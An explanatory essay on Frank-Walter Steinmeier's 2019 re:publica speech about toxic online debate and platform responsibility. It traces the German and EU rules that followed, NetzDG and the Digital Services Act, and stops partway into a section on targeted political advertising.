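# Frank-Walter Steinmeier's 2019 re:publica speech on democracy and the digital public sphere

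## What was the occasion, and why did a head of state speak there?

On 6 May 2019 Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the Federal President of Germany, opened re:publica, an annual Berlin conference on digital society, with a short speech about political debate online. He asked users to stay in the debate, the companies behind Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to take responsibility for democracy, and lawmakers to set democratic rules for those platforms. The Federal President is Germany's head of state but has little executive power, and influences politics mainly through speeches like this one.

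The programme published by re:publica (2019) lists Steinmeier on Stage 1 from 11:15 to 11:35, in German with live translation. His speech was billed as a "Grußwort" (words of greeting), a modest form that German dignitaries use to welcome guests to somebody else's event. The researcher and author Nanjira Sambuli then gave the opening keynote, about governments and corporations that profit when nobody reads the terms and conditions.

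The subject came from the year's motto, "tl;dr", internet slang for "too long; didn't read". In re:publica's *tl;dr*, the organisers dedicated the conference to the long read, the small print and the footnotes, and warned of slogans that people exploit to polarise society. Their supplement to the weekly der Freitag (2019) supported the motto with a 2016 Columbia University study in which 59 per cent of the links sampled drew no clicks. The supplement misreported this slightly, saying that 59 per cent of people shared content that nobody had clicked on. The organisers shared Steinmeier's concern about hasty argument online.

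Steinmeier's office put the German text on its website, and the housing-trade magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute (2019) linked to it. In English, the speech is available mostly through two partial translations. *Steinmeier calls out 'toxic' social media* (2019), a news report by Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle (DW), contains one. *German president calls for clampdown on freedom of speech, internet censorship* (2019), a Trotskyist attack on the speech published by the World Socialist Web Site, contains longer passages. The translations differ slightly in wording. For example, DW uses "seals of origin" for information, while the World Socialist Web Site uses "labels of origin".

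### What a Federal President can and cannot do

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, gives the president, the country's head of state, few powers. A special assembly elects the president for five years; half its members sit in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and the state parliaments choose the other half. The president signs bills into law, formally appoints the chancellor and ministers, and represents the country abroad. He cannot propose laws, which Article 76 reserves to the federal government, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and members of the Bundestag. Under Article 58, his formal orders take effect only once the chancellor or a minister has also signed them, but by long practice his speeches need no second signature.

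So when Steinmeier called for "democratic regulations", he was not presenting a draft law, and no ministry had to respond. It was an appeal whose effect depended on who was listening and whether anyone with the power to legislate acted on it.

Germany's highest court had settled how freely a president may speak five years before Steinmeier's speech. In 2013 his predecessor, Joachim Gauck, told pupils at a school that citizens should take to the streets and show "nutcases" their limits. The Forward reported that he was referring to protests by the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) against a centre for asylum-seekers in Berlin. The NPD sued, arguing that he had broken his duty of neutrality during an election campaign, and lost. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application by the National Democratic Party against the Federal President rejected* (2014), a president is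 generally free to decide how to carry out the representational and "integrative" tasks of the office, as long as he respects the constitution and the laws, including the parties' right to equal opportunities. Courts intervene only if he takes sides arbitrarily.

That ruling matters because Steinmeier gave the speech twenty days before a European election. He could talk about demagogues and agitation and criticize companies by name, but backing one party's plan for the internet over another's would have been much riskier. In the translated passages, he names Facebook, Twitter and YouTube but no party.

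The president's "integrative" role also partly explains why Steinmeier chose the subject. A president is supposed to hold a quarrelsome country together, and he took that duty seriously. Seventeen days after re:publica, at an event for the constitution's seventieth anniversary, he warned that "hatred and enmity" were starting to poison political debate (DW, *President calls for decency on German Basic Law anniversary*, 2019). By then, much of that debate took place on online platforms.

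### The conference and its audience

Tanja Haeusler, Johnny Haeusler, Andreas Gebhard and Markus Beckedahl, all from the German blogging scene, founded re:publica in 2007. About 700 people came to the first one. re:publica (2014) described its beginnings as an informal bloggers' get-together. The 2019 edition, the thirteenth, was held at STATION Berlin, a former railway depot, and expanded into neighbouring buildings because the organisers were running out of room.

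re:publica's *About* reports more than 25,000 visits over the three days, though a person who came every day could be counted three times. Kekst CNC's consultancy note *re:publica 2019* (2019) reports more than 20,000 registered visitors. By either figure, the event had grown beyond a gathering of bloggers. *About* also lists long-standing partnerships with Google, Microsoft, IBM, Deutsche Bank and the foundations close to the main political parties. Google owns YouTube, one of the three services Steinmeier named from the stage.

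According to Kekst CNC's note, more senior politicians took part in re:publica in 2019 than in any earlier year. Four federal ministers spoke, including the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, and so did the EU competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager. But no sitting chancellor appeared there until Scholz did in June 2022, according to DW's *Scholz first chancellor at re:publica digital festival* (2022).

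This audience could easily have reacted badly to a call for rules. Its core members had spent more than a decade fighting state plans for data retention, website blocking and surveillance. Beckedahl, who also founded the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, told der Freitag just before the conference that politicians had long neglected many of the questions raised by a digital society. He complained that they had shown real drive only when they could treat the internet as a threat, extend surveillance and cut back freedom.

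In the same interview, though, he asked for better democratic means of controlling and punishing the business practices of "Facebook, Google und Co", and said the companies should answer for the social consequences. Steinmeier went on to say something quite close to this. The audience distrusted controls on what users may do and say, but many of its members wanted tougher rules for the companies. A single law can impose both, since the usual way to make a platform responsible for speech is to make it police its users. The organisers knew this, and one of the year's programme themes was which regulation is necessary and which is illegitimate censorship, according to re:publica's *#rp19 re:view "Express Yourself"* (2019).

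### The disputes of that spring

Copyright was the most heated of them. In March 2019 the European Parliament had adopted a directive that made large sharing platforms liable for protected works uploaded by their users, unless the platforms made best efforts to license the material or keep it off. Opponents argued that a service the size of YouTube could comply only by using upload filters, which compare each file with a database of protected works before anyone can see it. Such software is bad at recognising parody or quotation, so it would block lawful posts too.

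Tens of thousands of people, many of them very young, marched against the directive in German cities on 23 March. Some of its defenders had blamed bots for the many protest messages, a jibe that re:publica's *#rp19 speaker Markus Beckedahl* (2019) repeats. The German government voted for the directive in April, although the coalition parties had called compulsory upload filters disproportionate in their agreement a year earlier. Beckedahl, who had helped to lead the campaign against the directive, spoke on Stage 1 two and a half hours after the president. The next day he debated with Axel Voss, the Christian Democrat who had steered the directive through the Parliament. The directive's opponents had just lost, so they had new reasons to ask what a politician meant by "rules".

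The European election of 26 May was another concern. On 10 April, with that election in mind, the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda heard experts on the resilience of democracies in the digital age. *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch* (Sängerlaub, 2019) was one of the written statements submitted. On 11 April the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2019), the parliamentary group of the Social Democrats, complained that many questions about disinformation campaigns remained unanswered because Facebook and Twitter kept the relevant data from researchers, and it wanted the operators held responsible. Steinmeier had been a Social Democratic foreign minister and the party's candidate for chancellor, so his demand of 6 May was already familiar in Berlin.

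The Cambridge Analytica affair lay behind the nervousness about elections. In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz, which collected information on the people who took it and on their friends, who had not consented. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. It is doubtful that the profiles changed many votes, but many people learned from the affair that a campaign could send different messages to different people without outsiders seeing them. Steinmeier had this practice in mind when he said that anyone placing political messages "tailored to data" should have to show their face.

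In February 2019 the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, ruled that Facebook was abusing its dominant position. It barred the company from combining data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites with users' Facebook accounts unless the users freely consented. Facebook appealed. The office's president, Andreas Mundt, also spoke at re:publica that week. According to Kekst CNC, both he and Vestager called for stricter and more effective regulation.

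Steinmeier also used the Basic Law's seventieth anniversary, which fell on 23 May, to argue that "liberty needs rules—and new liberties need new rules". Article 5 of the Basic Law provides for both liberty and rules. Its first paragraph protects freedom of opinion and forbids censorship, and its second allows limits based on general laws, the protection of young people and the right to personal honour. The constitution does not specify who should enforce those limits for speech hosted on a private company's servers.

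### The law already in force

Germany already had a contested answer to that last question. Steinmeier told his audience that he knew "there are already many rules", and the one he mentioned was the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). DW reported that Germany introduced the law at the start of 2019, five months before the speech. That date is a year too late. The Bundestag passed the act on 30 June 2017, it entered into force on 1 October 2017, and the networks had until 1 January 2018 to set up their complaints procedures. When Steinmeier spoke, all its duties had applied for sixteen months.

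The act covered commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. DW lists Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Instagram and Snapchat among them. The act did not cover professional networks such as LinkedIn and Xing, messaging services such as WhatsApp, or sites with their own edited journalism.

The act created no new speech offences. Its duties applied to content that broke one of about twenty existing provisions of the criminal code, including those on incitement to hatred, insult, defamation, threats and the display of Nazi symbols. DW writes of "offensive or hateful posts", but the act did not cover such posts if they were lawful.

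The procedure began with a complaint, usually from a user. The network had to review the post without delay and decide whether it was unlawful. If the post was obviously unlawful, the network had 24 hours to delete it or block it in Germany. For other unlawful posts, the limit was generally seven days. The network could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was true, or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulation body. It had to tell both the complainant and the author what it had decided and why. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report in German every six months on how many complaints it received, how many led to removal and how quickly.

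The maximum fine for a company was €50 million. Fines were meant for systematic failures, such as having no working complaints procedure or publishing a defective report. A wrong decision about a single post would not normally lead to one. DW's summary makes it sound as if a company would face the maximum fine for missing a single deadline.

The act was so unpopular at re:publica because employees of a private company decided, under time pressure, whether a post was criminal, and a court might never see it. A network could also be fined for leaving too much up, while the act set no penalty for taking too much down. DW attributes the charge of censorship to the far-right Alternative for Germany, but journalists' associations, digital-rights groups and David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had also opposed the bill in 2017.

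### An earlier speech, to publishers

Steinmeier had set out his views on media and digital debate once before, at the magazine publishers' annual summit on 7 November 2016, the day before Trump's election. He was still foreign minister and was standing in for Sigmar Gabriel, the economics minister. The text is available in English as *Speech by Foreign Minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier at the Publishers’ Summit* (Steinmeier, 2016).

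Steinmeier began with a newspaper headline that asked whether anyone was still interested in the truth. He granted that politicians had always lied, and that Hannah Arendt had written about it half a century earlier, but he was troubled that in some debates the truth no longer seemed to count at all. He argued that the world had grown more complicated and that the internet constantly confronted people with that complexity. They felt overwhelmed and reached for simple answers and firm identities. Populists and nationalists offered the simplest answer, "Us against them!"

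Steinmeier treated Facebook only as an aggravating factor. He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of "cognitive ease", the tendency to accept familiar information as true without questioning it, and said that "Facebook and co." made it all too easy for this weakness to thrive. He said readers should look for critical sources and break out of their "echo chambers", and publishers should stop chasing clicks and cutting their foreign correspondents. He also called for society to invest in schools, research, courts and the media, which he said "produce the truth".

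In his 2016 speech to publishers, Steinmeier asked nothing of the platforms and proposed no law, even though the government he served in was already pressing the networks over hate speech and published the draft NetzDG four months later. The closest he came to his 2019 speech was a passing remark near the end, when he praised the newspaper executive Mathias Döpfner for calling "V.i.S.d.P." the proudest five letters in the media world. In German publications, the abbreviation marks the named person who is responsible for the content under press law. Steinmeier presented it to the publishers as a point of honour, but by May 2019 he wanted something similar for political advertising on the platforms and was willing to have lawmakers require it.

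## What did he say was wrong with political debate online?

Steinmeier asked why political debates on the internet "so often tend to be toxic", in DW's translation. He said that anyone who cares about the future of democracy has to care about how people argue online.

Six weeks later, at the Kirchentag in Dortmund, a large Protestant lay congress, Steinmeier recalled his re:publica speech and was more specific about what he meant by "toxic". The official German text, Steinmeier's *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier zur Eröffnung der Podiumsdiskussion* (2019), lists several complaints. He said that the line between the sayable and the unspeakable was blurring, that storms of outrage broke out over trifles, that people gloated over the misfortunes of others, and that the bellowing of a few drowned out the decency of the many. Some of these complaints are about bad manners,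 but the last, which matters most to his argument, is about who gets heard.

Researchers usually call the bad manners "incivility". One common explanation is that people lose their inhibitions online. *Eine Analyse von Hasskommentaren auf den Facebook-Seiten reichweitenstarker deutscher Medien* (Hestermann, Hoven and Autenrieth, 2021) cites the psychologist John Suler, who argued in 2004 that people say things online that they would never say face to face, partly because they feel anonymous and cannot see the other person react. In *Wandel der Sprach- und Debattenkultur in sozialen Online-Medien*, a review of the German and international literature, Kümpel and Rieger are careful to ask why people *perceive* more incivility on social media. People can see more rudeness without there being more rude people, and Steinmeier believed something like this had happened.

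### A feed in which everything looks alike

In the passages that the World Socialist Web Site translated, Steinmeier blamed the news feed, the stream of posts that a user scrolls through. He said demagogues "will certainly have an easy time" as long as "the quick lie and the serious news item", confirmed fact and pure opinion, and reason and agitation appear there "undifferentiated alongside each other".

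A printed newspaper puts news, commentary and advertisements in different places and prints its own name on the front. In a feed, a report that took a week to check appears in the same frame, with the same buttons underneath, as a rumour someone invented in a minute. Readers have to work out who is behind each one, and few bother, so demagogues get some of the credibility of the serious press without doing its work. This is why Steinmeier wanted clear labels showing where information came from.

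In Zürn, Pfetsch and colleagues (2019), *Veränderungen der Kommunikation in der Gesellschaft und politische Konsequenzen*, the communication scholar Barbara Pfetsch describes the first two hours of the Paris attacks of November 2015. Victims filmed the attacks and uploaded the videos at once, Islamists posted claims of responsibility and hate speech in real time, and the police joined in live. Established news organisations, under pressure to keep up, spread unchecked information. Her example complicates Steinmeier's contrast a little, because serious news was also quick and unreliable in those hours.

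*Fakten statt Fakes*, a study of fake news in Germany by the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, provides evidence that quick lies have an advantage. Almost all the false stories it examined reached far more people than their corrections did. The corrections usually came 24 to 72 hours later, and sober corrections spread more slowly than emotional or sensational stories. In one exception, North Rhine-Westphalia's interior ministry quickly used Twitter to debunk a forged police instruction in the state.

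But a lie can spread faster than its correction and still make up very little of what people read. Penn CSSLab's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online* gives the example of posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation. Facebook reported in 2017 that these posts had reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but they made up only about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their feeds. David Rothschild, one of the researchers, grants that rare misinformation can have a large impact, but he warns against reading too much into big absolute numbers. Three days after the European election that had worried Steinmeier's audience, Maas (2019) said in *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas* that disinformation had mattered far less than many had expected, though this was a minister's early impression and not a measurement.

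Steinmeier complained that different kinds of content look alike online, and a feed sorted purely by time would have the same fault. Most researchers have instead studied whether the platforms' ranking of posts makes people more hostile, with mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), moved thousands of consenting American Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content, which suggests that the normal ranking had been promoting it. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Facebook had emergency measures in place for part of that period, so the normal feed in the comparison may have been milder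 than usual.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a clearer effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 US campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days. Volunteers who saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes warmed towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more cooled by about as much. The change was small, but ten days is a short time. The order of posts can therefore change how people feel about their opponents. It is less certain that the platforms' ordinary ranking has caused much of the hostility, and neither experiment included Germans, who choose among more than two main parties.

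### Is technology the right thing to blame?

The political scientist Jeanette Hofmann has a more basic objection to this kind of diagnosis. She set it out in a talk at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences on 30 November 2018, five months before Steinmeier spoke at re:publica. In *Digitalisierung, Öffentlichkeit, Demokratie*, she puts forward three theses.

She opens by arguing that democracy has always depended on media, because representative government over a large territory needs some way to spread political news. She borrows an idea from Benedict Anderson, the historian of nationalism, that newspapers helped create nations because citizens read the same news at the same time and knew that others were doing so too. Democratic demands for openness and inclusion in turn shaped what newspapers printed and how often.

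From this she argues that digital technology and democracy develop together, and that it is a mistake to see them as separate things, one acting on the other. Anderson wrote of "print capitalism", which required not only the printing press but also publishers with money to invest, readers who had turned from religious to secular books, and wide literacy in a shared language. Hofmann explains the rise of the internet in the same way. Into the 1990s it competed with a rival network design that the national postal authorities supported. In her account it won because governments were privatising telecommunications and Western societies had come to prize individual freedom and distrust central control, not because it was technically better. Those societies then used the technology to push further in the same direction.

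Hofmann's last thesis is that the change has shown that arrangements which had looked natural were choices, and fragile. Until about 2000, the mass media decided which people and ideas counted in public. They controlled the channels, so they could enforce journalistic standards, and they also limited what anyone could say to a large audience. Social networks gave everybody a way to reach a large audience. The new right was among the first political forces to use them well, which Hofmann thinks is no accident, since the mass media had largely shut it out.

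On this account, the layout of a feed may help the demagogues Steinmeier described, but so do the collapse of the old gatekeepers and a culture in which people constantly have to justify shared norms. Labelling posts addresses neither the loss of gatekeepers nor the change in culture. The old gatekeepers also kept out people who were not demagogues, and Hofmann counts their arrival as part of the same change.

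It would be unfair to call Steinmeier a simple technological determinist. In his 2016 speech to publishers, he described Facebook as worsening an existing weakness. At the Kirchentag, he himself criticised a "technology-fixated" view of democracy, although his target was enthusiasts who had expected digital tools to rescue politics. He also said there that people can redesign whatever they have designed, which is close to Hofmann's point about choices. In a March 2021 speech, printed in the Bundesregierung's bulletin, he called digital media neither a saviour of democracy nor a wrecking ball. The sentence about news feeds is more open to Hofmann's criticism, because it makes the demagogues' success depend on how a screen is arranged.

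### The giant who shrinks

Steinmeier then argued that the agitators were fewer than they seemed. "It is comparatively small groups who are making a disproportionately loud noise", he said, and he urged his listeners not to give up political spaces online to "the raging paper tigers", in the World Socialist Web Site's translation. When he repeated the appeal in his Kirchentag speech, the German word he used was "Scheinriesen", or seeming giants.

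The word comes from Michael Ende's *Jim Knopf und Lukas der Lokomotivführer* (1960), one of the most successful German children's books since the war. Its heroes meet Herr Tur Tur, who lives alone in a desert. He looks enormous from a distance but smaller as they approach, and close up he is as tall as anyone else.

A Scheinriese looks bigger the further one backs away, so the people who leave a debate in disgust make him more frightening to everybody else. The image is an argument for going closer. The phrase "paper tiger" loses this point about distance, because a paper tiger is harmless wherever one stands and can safely be ignored. At the Kirchentag Steinmeier took the image a little further, asking whether people wanted to retreat to a "digital Lummerland", the tiny island where Ende's story begins, put their feet up and switch on Netflix.

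The comparison is imperfect. Herr Tur Tur is a gentle vegetarian and harms nobody who approaches him. He is lonely because everyone who sees him runs away.

### How small are the groups?

The best-known German evidence, *Hass Auf Knopfdruck* (Kreißel, Ebner and colleagues, 2018), came out ten months before the speech. It combined data from Facebook comment sections with observation inside far-right chat groups, and found that a fairly small number of very active users was responsible for a disproportionate share of hateful far-right content. According to the Norwegian science site forskning.no, about 5 per cent of the accounts gave half of the likes on hateful comments, and 1 per cent gave a quarter. The same accounts took very little part in other discussions. Ebner told the broadcaster NDR that right-wing groups agreed on times and hashtags to push their subjects up Facebook's rankings.

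These figures count likes, which take much less effort than comments. But Facebook uses reactions to help decide which comments people see first, so a few hundred coordinated accounts can make a fringe opinion look like the prevailing view.

There are reasons to be cautious about the report. A small share of users produces most of almost everything online, including harmless content, so the 5 per cent figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for friendly comments. One of the two organisations behind the report, the Facebook group #ichbinhier, also campaigns against hateful comments. A lot of hostile commenting is also unplanned. On one German far-right Facebook page, most commenters had no link to any organised group.

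More recent American work tests the illusion itself. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, ran three studies with 1,090 people in total. They asked participants to guess how many users behave badly and compared the guesses with platform data. "Severely toxic" comments meant hateful, aggressive or disrespectful ones that might make people leave a discussion, according to Nautilus' *We Overestimate the Prevalence of Online Trolls*. ScienceBlog's *A Handful of Toxic Accounts Are Warping How Americans See Each Other* gives the results:

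| Behaviour | Average guess | Actual share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Had posted severely toxic comments on Reddit | 43% | 3% |
| Had shared false news on Facebook | 47% | 8.5% |

The guess about Reddit was about fourteen times too high. People saw a lot of harmful material and assumed that many people had written it, when a small and prolific group had. This finding is very close to Steinmeier's claim, and it adds figures. PsyPost's *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online* notes that the study was limited to American participants and to two kinds of behaviour on two platforms.

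In a 2021 German survey by the polling firm pollytix, reported in Reset's *Hass in Sozialen Medien* (2021), only 15 per cent of respondents said they often commented on politics online, and 63 per cent said they rarely or never did. Younger men and supporters of the Alternative for Germany (AfD) were over-represented among the frequent commenters. The online debate is therefore a poor sample of the country, as Steinmeier said. But that does not make everyone in it a Scheinriese, an apparent giant who looks smaller up close. Commenting often is not the same as agitating, and a group can be over-represented online and still be large. The AfD won 12.6 per cent of the vote in the 2017 federal election and 20.8 per cent in 2025. Steinmeier said at the Kirchentag that the loudest "do not stand for the majority", which is true of the AfD, but the party still has substantial support.

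### What he asked of users, and what it costs them

Steinmeier mainly asked users to stay and argue. He added that "freedom of opinion brings with it responsibility for opinion." Few would dispute this as an ethical principle, since people who are free to say what they like should still care whether it is true and how it affects others. But it would be contentious as a legal rule, because the Basic Law also protects irresponsible opinions, within the limits it sets. Steinmeier said this directly after remarking that new liberties need new rules, which left some doubt about whether he meant an ethical duty or a legal one. The charge of censorship arose partly from that doubt.

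The request to stay is harder on some people than on others. HateAid's *Lauter Hass leiser Rückzug* ("Loud hate, quiet retreat", 2024) reports a German survey in which 15 per cent of respondents had themselves been targets of online hate. Young women, people from immigrant families, and gay, lesbian and bisexual people were targeted especially often. Almost half of the young women had received an unsolicited nude picture, and one in five had experienced sexual harassment online. Of those targeted by online hate, 41 per cent said the attacks were about their political views.

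Online hate also affects many people who are not its targets. In a representative survey cited by Hestermann and colleagues, 10 per cent of respondents had experienced online hate themselves, but 42 per cent said worry had made them hold back in some way. Hestermann and colleagues call this "silencing". In the pollytix survey, more than a third of respondents had become more careful about voicing opinions online, and more than half had noticed that social media was bad for their state of mind.

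IDZ's *Hass im Netz* (2019), a nationwide study published two months after re:publica, starts from almost the same picture as Steinmeier, of a hateful minority trying to pass itself off as the dominant opinion. But it adds that many users are intimidated by the apparent superiority of such comments and hold back from defending their political views online. The illusion therefore drives out the people Steinmeier wanted to stay. Telling them that the giant is small may help those who have only watched from a distance, but it is not much use to a woman who has already received the threats and the pictures, because the danger she faced was no smaller up close.

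One answer is #ichbinhier ("I am here"), a group that Hannes Ley founded in December 2016 on a Swedish model, as Kreißel and colleagues recount. Its members enter hostile comment threads together, post civil replies and like one another's comments, so that nobody faces the crowd alone. Agitators use the same method of coordinated likes, so the group's approach is a little awkward for anyone who objects to the method itself.

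At the Kirchentag, Steinmeier said that no citizen acting alone could win back control online, and that the police and prosecutors should have the means to identify people who spread hatred under supposed anonymity and pursue them consistently.

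## What did he ask of platforms and lawmakers, and what became law?

If no citizen can win back control alone, somebody else has to help, and at re:publica Steinmeier named the companies and the lawmakers. His case for binding the companies is short. Pieced together from the passages that the World Socialist Web Site and DW translated, it runs like this:

1. "Liberty needs rules—and new liberties need new rules." (His words.)
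2. A company whose platform gives people room to argue about politics "bears responsibility for democracy, whether they like it or not". (His words, with the first half paraphrased.)
3. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have talked about this responsibility but have not met it. (Close to his words: he said that after many announcements and photo opportunities it was time for them "finally" to act.)
4. If those who bear such a responsibility do not meet it, lawmakers may make them. (A reconstruction. In the translated passages he mentions compulsion only for political advertising.)
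5. So there must be "democratic regulations". (His words.)

Steinmeier's opening argument is weaker than it sounds, because even if liberty needs rules, new liberties need new rules only where existing ones do not apply. Insult, for example, is a crime on Facebook just as it is in a pub. Malu Dreyer, who chaired the German states' broadcasting commission, took roughly this view at the media convention held alongside re:publica. Wohnungswirtschaft heute quotes her as saying that there was not much to invent, and that people should carry their values over from the analogue world. Steinmeier's complaint about the news feed was a better argument for new rules, because older press and criminal law hardly covered a company that writes almost nothing itself but decides what millions of people see next.

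With "whether they like it or not", Steinmeier was rejecting an old excuse. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg had told students in Rome that Facebook was a technology company, not a media company. But five weeks before the speech, he wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules, including common standards for political advertising. Steinmeier acknowledged the shift, saying he felt that Silicon Valley now understood the point.

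### From moral responsibility to legal duty

The argument depends mostly on an unstated assumption that the law should enforce this responsibility. People have many responsibilities that no sensible parliament would enforce, such as keeping promises to friends or checking a story before repeating it, so the argument needs a reason to treat this one differently.

Tobias Schmid, a German media regulator, gave a reason two months later in a text published by the Initiative kulturelle Integration (2019), an alliance that promotes social cohesion through culture. Under German law, he wrote, whoever creates a danger is responsible for it. He added that the big companies would gladly regulate the internet themselves, but the law does not work that way.

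This familiar principle covers part of the problem. A shopkeeper has to clear ice from the step, but nobody expects him to stop customers quarrelling about politics. Death threats, or a forged notice giving the wrong polling day, can reasonably be compared to the ice. Debate that is coarse and one-sided but lawful is more like the quarrel, and people will disagree about whether it is a danger at all.

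For those cases Steinmeier needed an argument about the platforms' power, and he made one at a media conference on 27 May, three weeks after re:publica. He called the "stranglehold of a few tech firms on the global media landscape" a danger to democracy, DW reported in *Social media has a 'clear responsibility'* (2019). That is a stronger reason for law, since nobody elected these firms and users cannot easily leave them, but it may call for different rules. In Verfassungsblog's *Die Meinungsmacht der Intermediäre* (2019), the media lawyer Dieter Dörr argued that the real problem was the platforms' potential power over opinion, and that the law should guarantee non-discriminatory access to them. The German states included a version of this in their 2020 Media Treaty, which forbids large search engines and social networks from disadvantaging journalistic content without good reason.

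At re:publica, Steinmeier did not say whether platforms should meet their "responsibility for democracy" by taking more down or by interfering less. He also left open who should write the rules. He said "the operator and possibly even lawmakers" must force sponsors of targeted political messages to identify themselves, which puts the company first and parliament second. On 27 May he spoke of platforms living up to "their requirements and standards", which could mean the companies' own. He addressed the question directly only in June, at the Kirchentag, where he asked who makes the rules in a democracy and answered "Am Ende wir selbst" (in the end, we do). He wanted statutes and international agreements, and said that an ethics of digitalisation had to be more than an appeal to private virtue.

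### The slogan turned round

In the speech's most quoted line, Steinmeier reversed a familiar slogan, saying the task was "die Demokratisierung des Digitalen" (the democratisation of the digital), not "die Digitalisierung von Demokratie" (the digitalisation of democracy).

Many people at re:publica had once hoped that digital technology would make politics more democratic. The German Pirate Party, which entered four state parliaments in 2011 and 2012, let its members draft and vote on policy through software, and enthusiasts expected online petitions and open data to give citizens a similar role in government. At the Kirchentag, Steinmeier said that these enthusiasts had the problem backwards and that technology itself had to be made democratic. He said this meant reclaiming political space from coarse, shortened language and from the enormous concentration of power in five Silicon Valley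 companies.

Making discussion on Facebook more polite and reducing the company's power by breaking it up are different tasks, and doing one would not accomplish the other.

Steinmeier used "democratisation" to mean that elected parliaments should set rules for the platform companies. Much of what he wanted in that sense has happened, though there is no sign that his speech caused it. In a March 2021 speech published by the German government, he described the EU as already working on a common rule book. "Democratisation" could also mean giving users a vote, which Facebook tried between 2009 and 2012. Users could vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of them took part. Fewer than one in a thousand took part in the last vote, and Facebook scrapped the system although most of them had voted to keep it.

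### Making the companies act

That rule book became the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. Its heaviest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023). Steinmeier's wording was broader, since "anyone" who creates a space for political discussion would include a volunteer who runs a village forum. The DSA's threshold exempts such small forums from the heaviest duties.

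Since August 2023, the company behind each of these services has had to assess every year how the service, including its ranking and advertising systems, might contribute to "systemic risks", which under the law include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. Each year an independent auditor checks this work, and the company publishes the results. Approved researchers can demand data from the company; in April 2019 the Social Democrats had complained of lacking such data. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

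This is the closest any statute comes to a "responsibility for democracy". Under it, the company judges first, then the auditor, then the Commission, and the courts if anyone sues. But the law does not define healthy civic discourse. Two companies could write respectable reports that reach opposite conclusions, one deciding that furious posts about migration damage civic discourse and the other that hiding them does.

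The DSA also displaced most of the NetzDG, the German law that had set deadlines of 24 hours and seven days for removing unlawful posts. A new German statute, written to fit the DSA, repealed those deadlines in May 2024. Platforms must now handle complaints promptly and carefully, give reasons for removing a post, and let the user appeal, if necessary to an outside dispute body. The remaining NetzDG provisions mainly require networks to name someone in Germany who can receive legal papers.

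With that, Germany largely lost the power to write and enforce the rules. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about a similar Austrian law, had ruled that a member state may not impose such general duties on platforms established in another member state. Most of the big American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Steinmeier's 2019 appeal to German lawmakers was therefore partly addressed to the wrong parliament, although he did say at the Kirchentag that the answer should be European.

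Enforcement has been slow. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, Facebook's owner, over deceptive advertising and the way it showed political content. That December it opened proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian presidential election, after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round. The Commission did not issue its first fine under the DSA until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading check marks, a defective advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The fine did not concern X's duty to assess risks to elections, which is the part of the law closest to Steinmeier's argument.

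Still, some people at re:publica came to see the DSA much as Steinmeier might have hoped. In 2025 the Hamburg media researcher Jan Rau gave a talk there about the law as an opportunity to make the digital public sphere more democratic, according to his institute, HBI (2025).

### Labels of origin

Steinmeier wanted "crystal clear" labels of origin for information in general, "above all when political advertising is involved". Lawmakers have done a lot about labelling political advertising but very little about labelling other information.

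One reason is that many different kinds of sources would need a label. The Luxembourg magazine forum (2020) lists news sites that keep to journalistic standards and publish their finances, companies and public authorities with their own agendas, influencers who follow sponsorship money, and collaborative projects such as Wikipedia and WikiLeaks, whose contributors may be unknown. Parties, organisations close to them, and foreign governments also run campaigns. A strict label would read "author unknown" on both a good Wikipedia article and a troll's post, and "Ministry of Defence" on both a true statement and a false one. Knowing the source helps readers who already have a view of it, but it doesn't show whether the content is right.

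A compulsory label for ordinary posts would also end anonymity, which has considerable protection under German law and which whistleblowers and people with violent ex-partners need. No European law requires such a label. The Media Treaty of 2020 requires a notice on posts generated automatically by software through accounts made to look human. The DSA requires every advertisement on a platform to show that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if someone else did, and the main criteria for showing it to that user.

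The fine against X comes closest to enforcing a label of origin for ordinary accounts. Twitter once gave its blue check mark to accounts whose identity it had verified. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could pay for one, and the Commission found that this deceived users about who was behind an account. X did not have to offer a check mark, but it was not allowed to offer one that misled users.

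### Who pays for a targeted message

A law that met Steinmeier's demand about targeted messages would have to define a political message. On the day he spoke, a panel including a Facebook representative discussed how to define one at the media convention.

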